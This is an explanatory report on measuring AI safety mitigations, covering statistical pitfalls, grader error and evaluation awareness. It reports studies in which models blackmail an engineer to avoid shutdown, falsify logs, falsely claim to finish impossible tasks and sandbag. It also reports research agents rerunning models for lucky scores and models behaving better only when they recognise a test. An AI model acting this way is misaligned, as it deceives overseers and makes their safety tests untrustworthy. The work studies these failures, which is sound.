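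A test is saturated when models already score so well that it can't show further progress. In an exact McNemar test with one answer per prompt, the p-value can't drop below 5% unless at least six prompts change, all in the same direction. If the old model fails on only five of the 500 prompts, even a perfect mitigation can't produce a significant result. The developer could truthfully report that failures fell by 100%, from five to none, but this would be poor evidence that the mitigation worked. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% on prompt injection would mean about one failure in 500 attempts, so OpenAI would need a far larger or harder test to measure the next improvement.

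Harder tests can often provide the same evidence with fewer trials. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-team campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark testing whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But a campaign that broke safe and unsafe models equally often would provide no evidence, whatever its success rate. The campaign also counts as a single trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to the earlier ones.

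### Prompts selected because they failed

A test made up of prompts the old model failed can show a large improvement even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the old model has a 20% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. The developer runs each prompt once and keeps the 200 that failed, so the old model's recorded failure rate on those prompts is 100%. If the developer runs the unchanged model on them again, about 40 will fail, and the recorded failure rate will drop to about 20%.

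This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next run. The effect is smaller when some prompts fail reliably. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts always failed and the other 900 failed 10% of the time, the developer would keep the roughly 190 that failed. On a retest of the unchanged model, about 109 of those would fail again, a false improvement of 43%.

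Keeping every prompt that failed at least once in several attempts includes more prompts that failed by chance. With ten attempts, a prompt that fails only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being selected. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) selects prompts that drew at least one unsafe and helpful answer from a batch, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses when building training data. A developer that reused such a collection as a test could not treat those first failures as the "before" score.

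To correct for this, the developer should rerun the old model on the selected prompts at the same time as the new one, with the same settings, number of attempts and grader for both. In the first example, the old model would fail on about 40 of the 200 prompts. If the new model fails on 20, the mitigation has halved the failure rate. Without the rerun, the developer would report a 90% reduction.

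Rerunning an unchanged model is useful even when the prompts were not selected, since the two runs should agree within the margin of error. A large difference would suggest a fault in the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* runs a null test on two samples from the same model, and *SafeStart* reruns its original model with the requests in a different order. Selection can also exaggerate a mitigation's effect when a developer tries many and keeps the one with the best score, which the next section discusses.

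### Errors made by the grader

More prompts and more runs reduce chance, but they leave the grader's mistakes in place. A grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it marks as unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it marks as safe. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the true failure rate and the one the grader reports, which in these terms is:

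reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Even a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity can understate a mitigation's effect. If the true failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, the measured rate will fall from 7.4% to 3.9%, which is a relative reduction of 47% instead of the true 80%. In 10,000 answers from the new model, the grader will flag 90 of the 100 unsafe answers and 297 safe ones, so more than three quarters of the apparent failures will be false alarms.

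If the developer knows both error rates, it can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.0735 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 5% for the old model and (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 1% for the new one. Dividing by 0.87 also enlarges any random error. With a poor grader, whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the corrected rate can be almost useless.

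Both versions need the same grader with the same instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a grader's prompt with the same definition of harm and applied them to the same answers. The measured failure rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A developer that reworded its grader's prompt between two tests could therefore measure a 24-point improvement in a model that had not changed. Measured failure rates varied most for copyright requests, by 39.6 points, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful there. They varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. They did not vary for harassment, but no answer in that category counted as harmful under any wording, so this is weak evidence that the grader is reliable.

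In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the wording of the grading prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the estimated score on a sample from the safety benchmark AILuminate, while the choice among three graders accounted for 43.8%. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected different graders differently. Zhang's main experiment used only one grader, so it could not separate that effect from the general effect of wording, which may explain why the two results appear to disagree. Both results suggest trying several graders. In Messing's projections, using three graders with three grading prompts each cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single grader and prompt, at nine times the cost. Adding test prompts does not remove this kind of error, so a very large test with one grader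 can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong score.

### When the grader treats the two versions differently

If the grader makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the false alarms cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other. In the example, dividing the reported fall of 3.48 points by 0.87 gives the true fall of 4 points. But a mitigation often changes how a model writes, and the new style may be easier or harder to grade correctly. The table shows how this could affect the results from the grader described above.

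| What happens to the grader's accuracy on the new version | True failure rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 5% to 1% | 7.4% to 3.9% |
| Specificity falls to 93%, because the model now discusses dangerous topics safely where it used to refuse | 5% to 1% | 7.4% to 7.8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 50%, because harmful answers now open with an apology | 5% to 5% | 7.4% to 5.4% |

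A good mitigation appears to make the model slightly worse in the second row, and a useless one appears to remove more than a quarter of the failures in the third.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one automated grader scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, because the grader was close to guessing on Gemma 3's answers and somewhat better on Qwen's. The error may well be smaller for two versions of one chatbot than for two unrelated models answering exam questions, but a developer can't assume that, especially when the mitigation aims to change the wording of answers.

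Lee and colleagues show that their correction works even when the human-checked answers come from a different mix of prompts, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler objects that these rates may differ between models, so the developer should estimate them separately for each. He generally got better results from PPI++, which starts with the human-labelled rate for a sample of one model's answers and adjusts it using the grader's scores on the full test. On the biology questions, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size.

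Different models can also produce different kinds of bad output. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, altered models' internal features and found that strong interventions produced garbled text, which a safety grader marked as unsafe. They counted an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it was unsafe and coherent, and checked the results with a second grader and a human audit. *SafeStart* also screens for answers that mostly repeat themselves. If a mitigation garbles a model's answers, evaluators need to check the coherence of answers graded safe as well as those graded unsafe, because another grader might score the same nonsense as safe.

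All of these corrections depend on people labelling a sample of answers from both versions, preferably without knowing which version produced them. The sample has to include answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged, so that people can find the harm it missed. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate. If people check only 100 safe answers, the error in that estimate alone gives the corrected 1% rate a standard error of about 1.9 points. With 2,000, it is about 0.4 points.

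Sensitivity is harder to estimate because the estimate depends on unsafe answers, and a random sample of 1,000 answers from the new model would contain only about ten. The developer can label a larger share of the flagged answers and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. If the labels show that the grader is poor, or much better on one version than the other, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

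## Testing whether the model learned the behaviour or the test

A developer that has ruled out chance and grader error knows that the model does better on the test. The model may still behave as badly as before on everything else, for three common reasons.

One way a model can learn the test is contamination, which means that the test prompts, or answers to them, are in the training data. This is usually accidental, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published tests and articles about them. Searching the data for exact copies will miss translations and paraphrases. A safer approach is to experiment on a model that is older than the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, when they studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from blackmailing people in a well-known test. The models they used had finished pretraining,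 the initial training on large amounts of text, before Anthropic published the test.

A developer can also write training cases that closely resemble the test. Suppose a chatbot writes bank scam scripts aimed at pensioners, and the developer trains it to refuse a thousand such requests with different names and banks. The model may learn to refuse fraud, or to refuse any message that mentions a pensioner and a bank, and its test score would be the same in both cases.

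Finally, a developer can keep the test out of training but try many versions of the model and release whichever scores best. Each choice based on those scores fits the model a little more closely to the test's particular prompts.

### Three sets of test cases

To tell a broad improvement from a narrow one, the developer can run the old and new models on three sets of cases. For the chatbot above, the first set would repeat the training requests with new names. The second would contain bank scams aimed at pensioners, written by someone who had not seen the training data. The third would contain other kinds of fraud, such as fake invoices or a romance scam that develops over a long conversation. The table gives hypothetical results for a chatbot that fails on 20% of each set before the mitigation.

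| Cases like the training data | Unseen cases of the same kind | Cases of a different kind | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 2% | 20% to 3% | 20% to 5% | The model is less willing to help with fraud in general |
| 20% to 2% | 20% to 3% | 20% to 19% | The model learned to refuse this kind of scam and little else |
| 20% to 2% | 20% to 18% | 20% to 20% | The model learned the training cases |
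| 20% to 2% | 20% to 3% | 20% to 30% | The training fixed one problem and made another worse |
| 20% to 19% | 20% to 19% | 20% to 20% | The training had little effect, perhaps because there was too little of it |

Test sets differ in difficulty, so the developer needs the old model's failure rate on each one. The unfamiliar set also has to be large enough to detect a real improvement, or a good mitigation may seem not to have generalised.

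Deciding how different the unfamiliar cases should be takes some judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used cases from a new setting but with the same underlying cause. A model that lies under pressure, for example, has a different problem from one that lies because a user told it to. A mitigation for the first might do nothing for the second, but that would not mean the model had merely learned the test.

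### The best of twenty useless mitigations

Suppose a developer tries 20 mitigations, none of which has any effect, and tests each on the same 200 prompts. The true failure rate is 10%, so each version should fail about 20 times, give or take some luck. The standard error of each score is √(0.1 × 0.9/200) ≈ 2.1 points. If the scores vary independently, the lowest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

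10% − 1.87 × 2.1 points ≈ 6%

The developer would probably report a relative reduction of about 40% for a mitigation that does nothing. With 100 useless mitigations, the best would score about 5%. With 20 mitigations and 2,000 prompts, the best would score about 8.8%. A larger test therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Rerunning the winner on the same prompts will expose the mistake if the low score came from run-to-run luck. But retraining can also change which prompts a model fails on. A version that happens to do better on these 200 prompts than on others will score 6% on every rerun, so measuring its true failure rate requires new prompts.

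Holm's procedure can correct for the 20 attempts if the developer chose all 20 mitigations before testing any of them. Developers more often look at the failures, change something and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual corrections don't cover this, because each new attempt depends on earlier results from the same data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the effect in machine learning competitions, where teams submit many versions and their public leaderboard scores keep rising after their true performance has stopped improving. Hardt warns that the same can happen with a company's internal benchmark for choosing between models.

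### Protecting the final test

The simplest remedy is a final test that the developer uses only once. The developer picks the best of the 20 mitigations using one set of prompts, then tests only that mitigation on another set. In the example, the winner would score about 10% on the final test, and the developer would learn that it didn't work. If the developer then adjusts the mitigation and runs the final test again, that test has become part of development, and the developer needs a new one.

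Someone therefore has to keep writing new test cases, preferably after training has finished. Outside testers can help by keeping their prompts private. If testers report a failure and the developer fixes it, as happened with SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra, the retest should include requests the developer could not have trained on.

A developer can also limit how much it learns from each use of the test. Dwork and colleagues worked out the theory of this with their reusable holdout. The developer can see the development prompts but not the hidden ones, and can query the hidden ones only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm works as follows:

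1. It calculates the model's failure rate on the development prompts and on the hidden prompts.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point with some random noise added, it returns the development rate. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
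4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single hidden prompt can influence the answer, a property called differential privacy. The developer therefore learns about the hidden prompts as a group but too little about any one of them to tune the model to it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden prompts, as long as the number of queries that reveal overfitting (a model doing well only on the data its developer tuned it to) grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of hidden prompts.

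The guarantee requires far more data than most safety tests have. A developer who wants 20 answers, all accurate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and sets the budget at one would need about 4.5 million hidden prompts under the formula in the main theorem. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible, but a few hundred prompts would still be too few.

The same paper also gives a limit that is easier to use. Suppose a useless mitigation has probability β of passing a fresh test, and the developer has already received k answers from that test, each only a pass or a fail. The chance that the next useless mitigation passes is then at most 2^k × β. If β is 0.1% and there have been five earlier answers, the limit is 3.2%. This guarantee does not apply if the developer reads every failed response after each run. A later paper, *The Generic Holdout* (2018), proposes a method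 in which researchers can explore one set of data freely and confirm what they find on a hidden set, receiving only yes-or-no answers.

Alternatively, a developer could fix the final test and its pass mark in advance and still experiment freely until then. Hardt considers fixing the whole analysis in advance too restrictive for modern data work. That is a fair objection to fixing every step of development, but not to fixing only the final test.

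### Training Claude against blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* put models in fictional dilemmas where they could achieve their goals only by causing harm. For example, a model facing shutdown could blackmail an engineer who was having an affair. Anthropic's later *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model took the harmful option across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 cases similar to the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically but doesn't. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.

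The quality of the responses made a large difference. The researchers generated new responses with added instructions to think carefully about ethics, then trained Sonnet 4 on the responses without those instructions. The new responses explained why the AI should not take the harmful option, and Sonnet 4's rate fell to about 3%.

They also tried training data that looked much less like the tests. In this "difficult advice" set, Claude advises a user who has an ethical dilemma, but has no dilemma of its own and takes no action. The table compares the results and gives the size of the training data in tokens (words or parts of words).

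| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices across the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas like the tests, with better reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models have about the same score, but the 1% for the model trained on giving advice is much better evidence of a general change, because the three tests differ in kind from the cases it was trained on. The model trained on dilemmas was tested on unseen cases of the same kind as its training data. A broader automated assessment supported this reading. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on dilemmas had not reduced misalignment on the audit measures that the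 researchers kept separate.

Unfamiliar training data was not enough by itself. For the advice set, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the model still took the harmful option 19% of the time. Other broad training also helped. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

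Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Comparing releases gives weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, but this comparison shows why near-perfect blackmail scores can mislead. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the agentic misalignment test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but Haiku 4.5 is the only one of them that was trained on similar cases.

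Even the better-trained models have passed only a limited range of tests. In a follow-up on its alignment blog, Anthropic describes new simulated workplaces in which frontier models altered records, hid code changes and mislabelled transcripts.

### Keeping tests away from automated researchers

When AI agents do the research, they can try far more than 20 mitigations. Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small downloadable models. The problems included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem, so the researchers had to guard against methods that only improved test scores.

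The researchers gave the tests three roles. The agents developed their methods on three to five benchmarks per problem. They could see each benchmark's name and their scores on it, but not the test examples. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these results with a geometric mean, so a single benchmark without improvement reduced a method's overall score to zero.

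The researchers kept another benchmark under a separate user account that the agents could not read. They used it to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer give an unbiased score for the method they chose. To get an unbiased score, they used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a model also grades the conversation. They did not use these audits to select anything.

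The share of the gap that the best methods closed on the development benchmarks ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every problem and conversation length. These results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour beyond the development benchmarks.

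The development scores were a poor guide to how much better the best methods were, though. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods already gave most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each problem, so they could not tell whether progress stopped or only slowed higher in the ranking.

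Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On three unseen benchmarks, it closed 69.4% of the gap on one and 2.0% on another, and made the model worse on the third by 11.9% of the gap. They conclude that the method was specific to the benchmark, but given the 69.4% result, I would call its generalisation unpredictable. Their larger experiment on jailbreaks is more convincing evidence that gains can be specific to a benchmark. Three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and every team's average change on the unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

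Some agents tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in another ten it used training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the flagged methods became a final result, although one lucky rerun reached the top three for its problem. The monitor may have missed other cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Outside Anthropic, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar problems in runs at Arcadia Impact, where agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score.

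Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the Petri conversations, so a blind spot in that model could affect every audit. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, but the 65% is a development score and therefore weaker evidence than the audits of the small models.

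### When a narrow fix is enough

A developer could object that it has to fix the failures it knows about, whether or not the fix generalises. If people are using a particular jailbreak to get instructions for weapons, blocking it prevents harm immediately. Kutasov and colleagues agree that training directly on the test cases is sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. They object to doing so for blackmail because they see blackmail as one symptom of a much broader failure.

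The objection is strongest when the tested cases cause a large share of the real harm and people can't easily switch to another method. If one jailbreak accounted for 60% of a chatbot's harmful answers to real users, blocking it would remove up to 60% of the harm, even if the model learned nothing general. If half of those users found another jailbreak that worked just as well, the reduction would be 30%, which might still justify the work.

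The objection fails when the test cases matter mainly as a sign of a broader problem. Claude will probably never encounter the fictional engineer with the affair, so training it not to blackmail him prevents almost no harm directly. That training also removes the warning the test used to give, so the developer would need a different test of the broader problem before claiming to have made the model safer.

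## Testing whether the model behaves well because it recognises the test

New test cases can show that a model has learned more than how to handle the old cases, but the model may still recognise the new ones as tests. A chatbot might refuse a new set of scam requests because it has become less willing to help with fraud, or because it has learned what safety testers' messages look like. In the second case, it could still help real fraudsters.

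### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Suppose a coding agent finds a file of passwords somewhere suspiciously convenient. It might be able to identify the set-up as artificial if asked. It might also write this unprompted in its reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer or act. And it might leave the passwords alone because the set-up looks artificial. Testers need to measure these three things separately, because a model can mention the test and then act as it would have anyway, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

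Models have been able to recognise tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Human reviewers scored 0.81 on ordinary chats, slightly better than the best models, and almost 1 on the agent transcripts. The models also guessed "test" too often, so they would presumably mistake some real users for testers.

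This ability matters for safety scores only if models act on it. *WARP* examines six models on four public benchmarks that measure how often prompt injection works on browser agents. When asked what the transcripts were for, the models classed more than half of the transcripts from each benchmark as evaluations. On one benchmark, adding an explicit cue that the task was an evaluation lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A neutral cue of the same length did not lower it, which suggests that the content of the cue caused the drop.

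The easiest measure is how often a model mentions being tested, but a low count can be misleading because a model may act on a suspicion without stating it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no mentions in most of the downloadable models it ran through agentic misalignment scenarios, the family that includes Anthropic's blackmail test, so it also looks for awareness in the models' internal activity.

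### How suspicion changes the failure rate

Write s for the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, a for its failure rate in those cases, and u for its failure rate in the rest:

measured failure rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 15% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 20% of cases, the measured failure rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.2%. If training makes it suspect a test in 80% of cases, the measured rate falls to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%. The developer would report a 69% relative reduction, although the model's disposition (how it behaves given what it believes about its situation) hasn't changed.

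The table compares this case with two others. It assumes that the model suspects a test in 5% of real use, both before and after the mitigation.

| Version | Suspects a test | Failure rate when it suspects | Failure rate when it doesn't | Measured failure rate | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mitigation | 20% | 1% | 15% | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| After, if the model is only more suspicious | 80% | 1% | 15% | 3.8% | 14.3% |
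| After, if the model only behaves better | 20% | 1% | 3% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| After, if both are true | 80% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The last two versions have nearly the same test score, but one of them fails more than three times as often in real use.

Training can also produce a false improvement without making the model more likely to suspect a test. Suppose that, both before and after training, the model suspects a test in 80% of evaluation cases and 5% of cases in real use. Training lowers its failure rate from 10% to 1% when it suspects a test, but the rate stays at 15% when it doesn't. The measured failure rate falls from 11% to 3.8%, but the rate in real use only falls from 14.8% to 14.3%. A developer that only tracked how often the model suspected a test would miss this.

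The same error can also make a harmless mitigation look harmful. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time when it suspects a test and 15% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs before the mitigation and 80% after, the measured failure rate rises from 18% to 27%.

This problem mostly affects evaluations of changes to the model and comparisons between releases. When a developer tests the same weights with an output filter on and off, the model usually has the same information about its situation both times, so recognising the test can't explain much of the difference. But it can still make both measured rates too low or too high.

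### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, faced this problem in a study of training against scheming, published in September 2025. A scheming model pursues a goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it. The researchers measured a broader category they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

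Researchers used a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment to train its o3 and o4-mini models to follow a short set of written principles, mainly to avoid covert actions and deception. The models learned from examples that reasoned about the principles before acting, and were then rewarded for following them through reinforcement learning. The tests used situations unlike those in the training. In one, the model records values above a required limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the test is whether it claims to have finished.

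Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned tests more often. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) said that some of the training at least doubled evaluation awareness. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3.

To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning, copied from other transcripts, where the model had not mentioned a test. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely. Hobbhahn suggests that the models' behaviour may have depended on several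 considerations, or that deleting the visible reasoning left some of the underlying recognition in place.

A rough calculation shows that stated awareness can explain very little of the fall. If the original o3 never took a covert action in the 2.3% of cases where it mentioned a test, its rate in the other cases was about 13.3%. Raising the mentions to 4.5% would then lower the overall rate only to about 12.7%, far above 0.4%. For suspicion alone to produce 0.4%, the trained model would have to suspect a test in about 97% of cases and almost never mention it.

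Recognising the test seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in covert actions. It is quite plausible that the model became more honest in general and also learned to be especially careful when a situation resembles a test. The study couldn't measure how much each contributed, so it doesn't establish that covert actions would fall thirtyfold in real use.

### Where the awareness comes from

Removing mentions of tests from the training examples may not prevent evaluation awareness from increasing. According to Hobbhahn, OpenAI and Apollo filtered out examples with evaluation awareness early in deliberative alignment, and awareness still rose over a fairly small training run.

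Some test recognition comes from training that has nothing to do with safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined an early stage of o3's development in which reinforcement learning was meant only to improve the model's abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no such tests. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

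Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean something broader than recognising a test: any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model is metagaming if it looks for hidden tests of its code, or if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying. Metagaming also increased in tests of ability. They suggest that it may help a model earn reward in many kinds of training. If so, large amounts of reinforcement learning might tend to produce it in any sufficiently capable model.

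A model can use obscure words for being tested. One version of o3 increasingly wrote about "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and used the name of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for almost anything to do with safety tests. A developer that searched the model's reasoning for "test" or "evaluation" would miss many of these cases.

Later training changed metagaming much more in one test than in another. Between the end of abilities training and the released o3, metagaming in the impossible programming task fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where a high score would supposedly block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

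The log test gave what looks like the best result, with metagaming falling from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have stopped falsifying logs for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had not yet found a way to distinguish these explanations. They also warn that punishing a model for such reasoning could teach it to hide the reasoning, which would make a fall in stated awareness even harder to interpret.

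### Suppressing awareness inside Claude

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, a tester may do better to change the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers looked for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts) that had become much stronger during alignment training. Several concerned fake or suspicious content, fiction, or AI safety. The researchers then weakened some of these features while the model was running, a technique called steering.

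The Longterm Wiki reports one such intervention, which suppressed an internal direction that distinguished tests from conversations. The rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original perfect score had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. Hobbhahn notes that steering against some features made Sonnet 4.5 behave more like the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which talked less about tests and misbehaved more. Some of the apparent improvement between the two releases may have come from better recognition of tests.

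The result is also somewhat reassuring, since the model still behaved well at least 91% of the time. But the suppression was incomplete, and weakening a feature for "AI safety" might make the model less cautious as well as less suspicious. Strong steering can also garble its answers, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. Suppressing an unrelated feature equally strongly would show how much of the increase in bad behaviour came from disrupting the model.

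Later models have not become less aware of being tested. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 by a different procedure, yet Hobbhahn notes that its stated awareness ended up close to Sonnet 4.5's. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator use tools for reading the model's internal activity to examine each transcript from an automated safety audit. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

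These percentages measure how often awareness mattered, but not how it changed the model's behaviour. If awareness led Mythos 5.2 to behave better, the audit made the model look safer than it is, but if the model ignored a danger because it thought the danger was fictional, the audit made it look less safe. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. This seems a fair criticism, since Anthropic had already shown with Sonnet 4.5 how one might estimate the effect.

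Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that the company's ways of measuring this are imperfect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Sandbagging could distort the baseline rather than the final score, because a model that hid a dangerous ability before the mitigation was applied would appear not to need it.

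### When models do worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published on 3 November 2026, found that awareness made models look less safe than they are, contrary to what the evidence above might suggest. It compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The difference between the two is the evaluation-production gap. The test measured whether an agent respected a warning it came across during a long task. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

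All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they were more likely to recognise the test as an evaluation than to mistake real use for one. Depending on the model, their reasoning included a statement that they were in an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, 61.3% of attempts succeeded. When it took the test for one of resistance to prompt injection, only 22.8% did, compared with 46.1% overall. In those cases, the model may have disregarded the warning because it looked like text planted by an attacker, which a model should ignore to pass a prompt injection test.

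Badly written warnings might also explain that correlation, by making models both suspect an attack and ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the models. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective of the evaluation raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it substantially. This shows that beliefs about the objective can change the score, although telling a model that a test is about respecting warnings also comes close to telling it to respect them.

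Wrong guesses about the objective probably don't explain the whole gap. If the models had inferred the correct objective in every attempt and succeeded 61.3% of the time, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, which is more than the smallest gap but well under half of the largest. The test may also have been harder than the real cases. Infobae reports that the researchers describe the match between the test and the real cases as approximate, and six models are too few to support a general rule.

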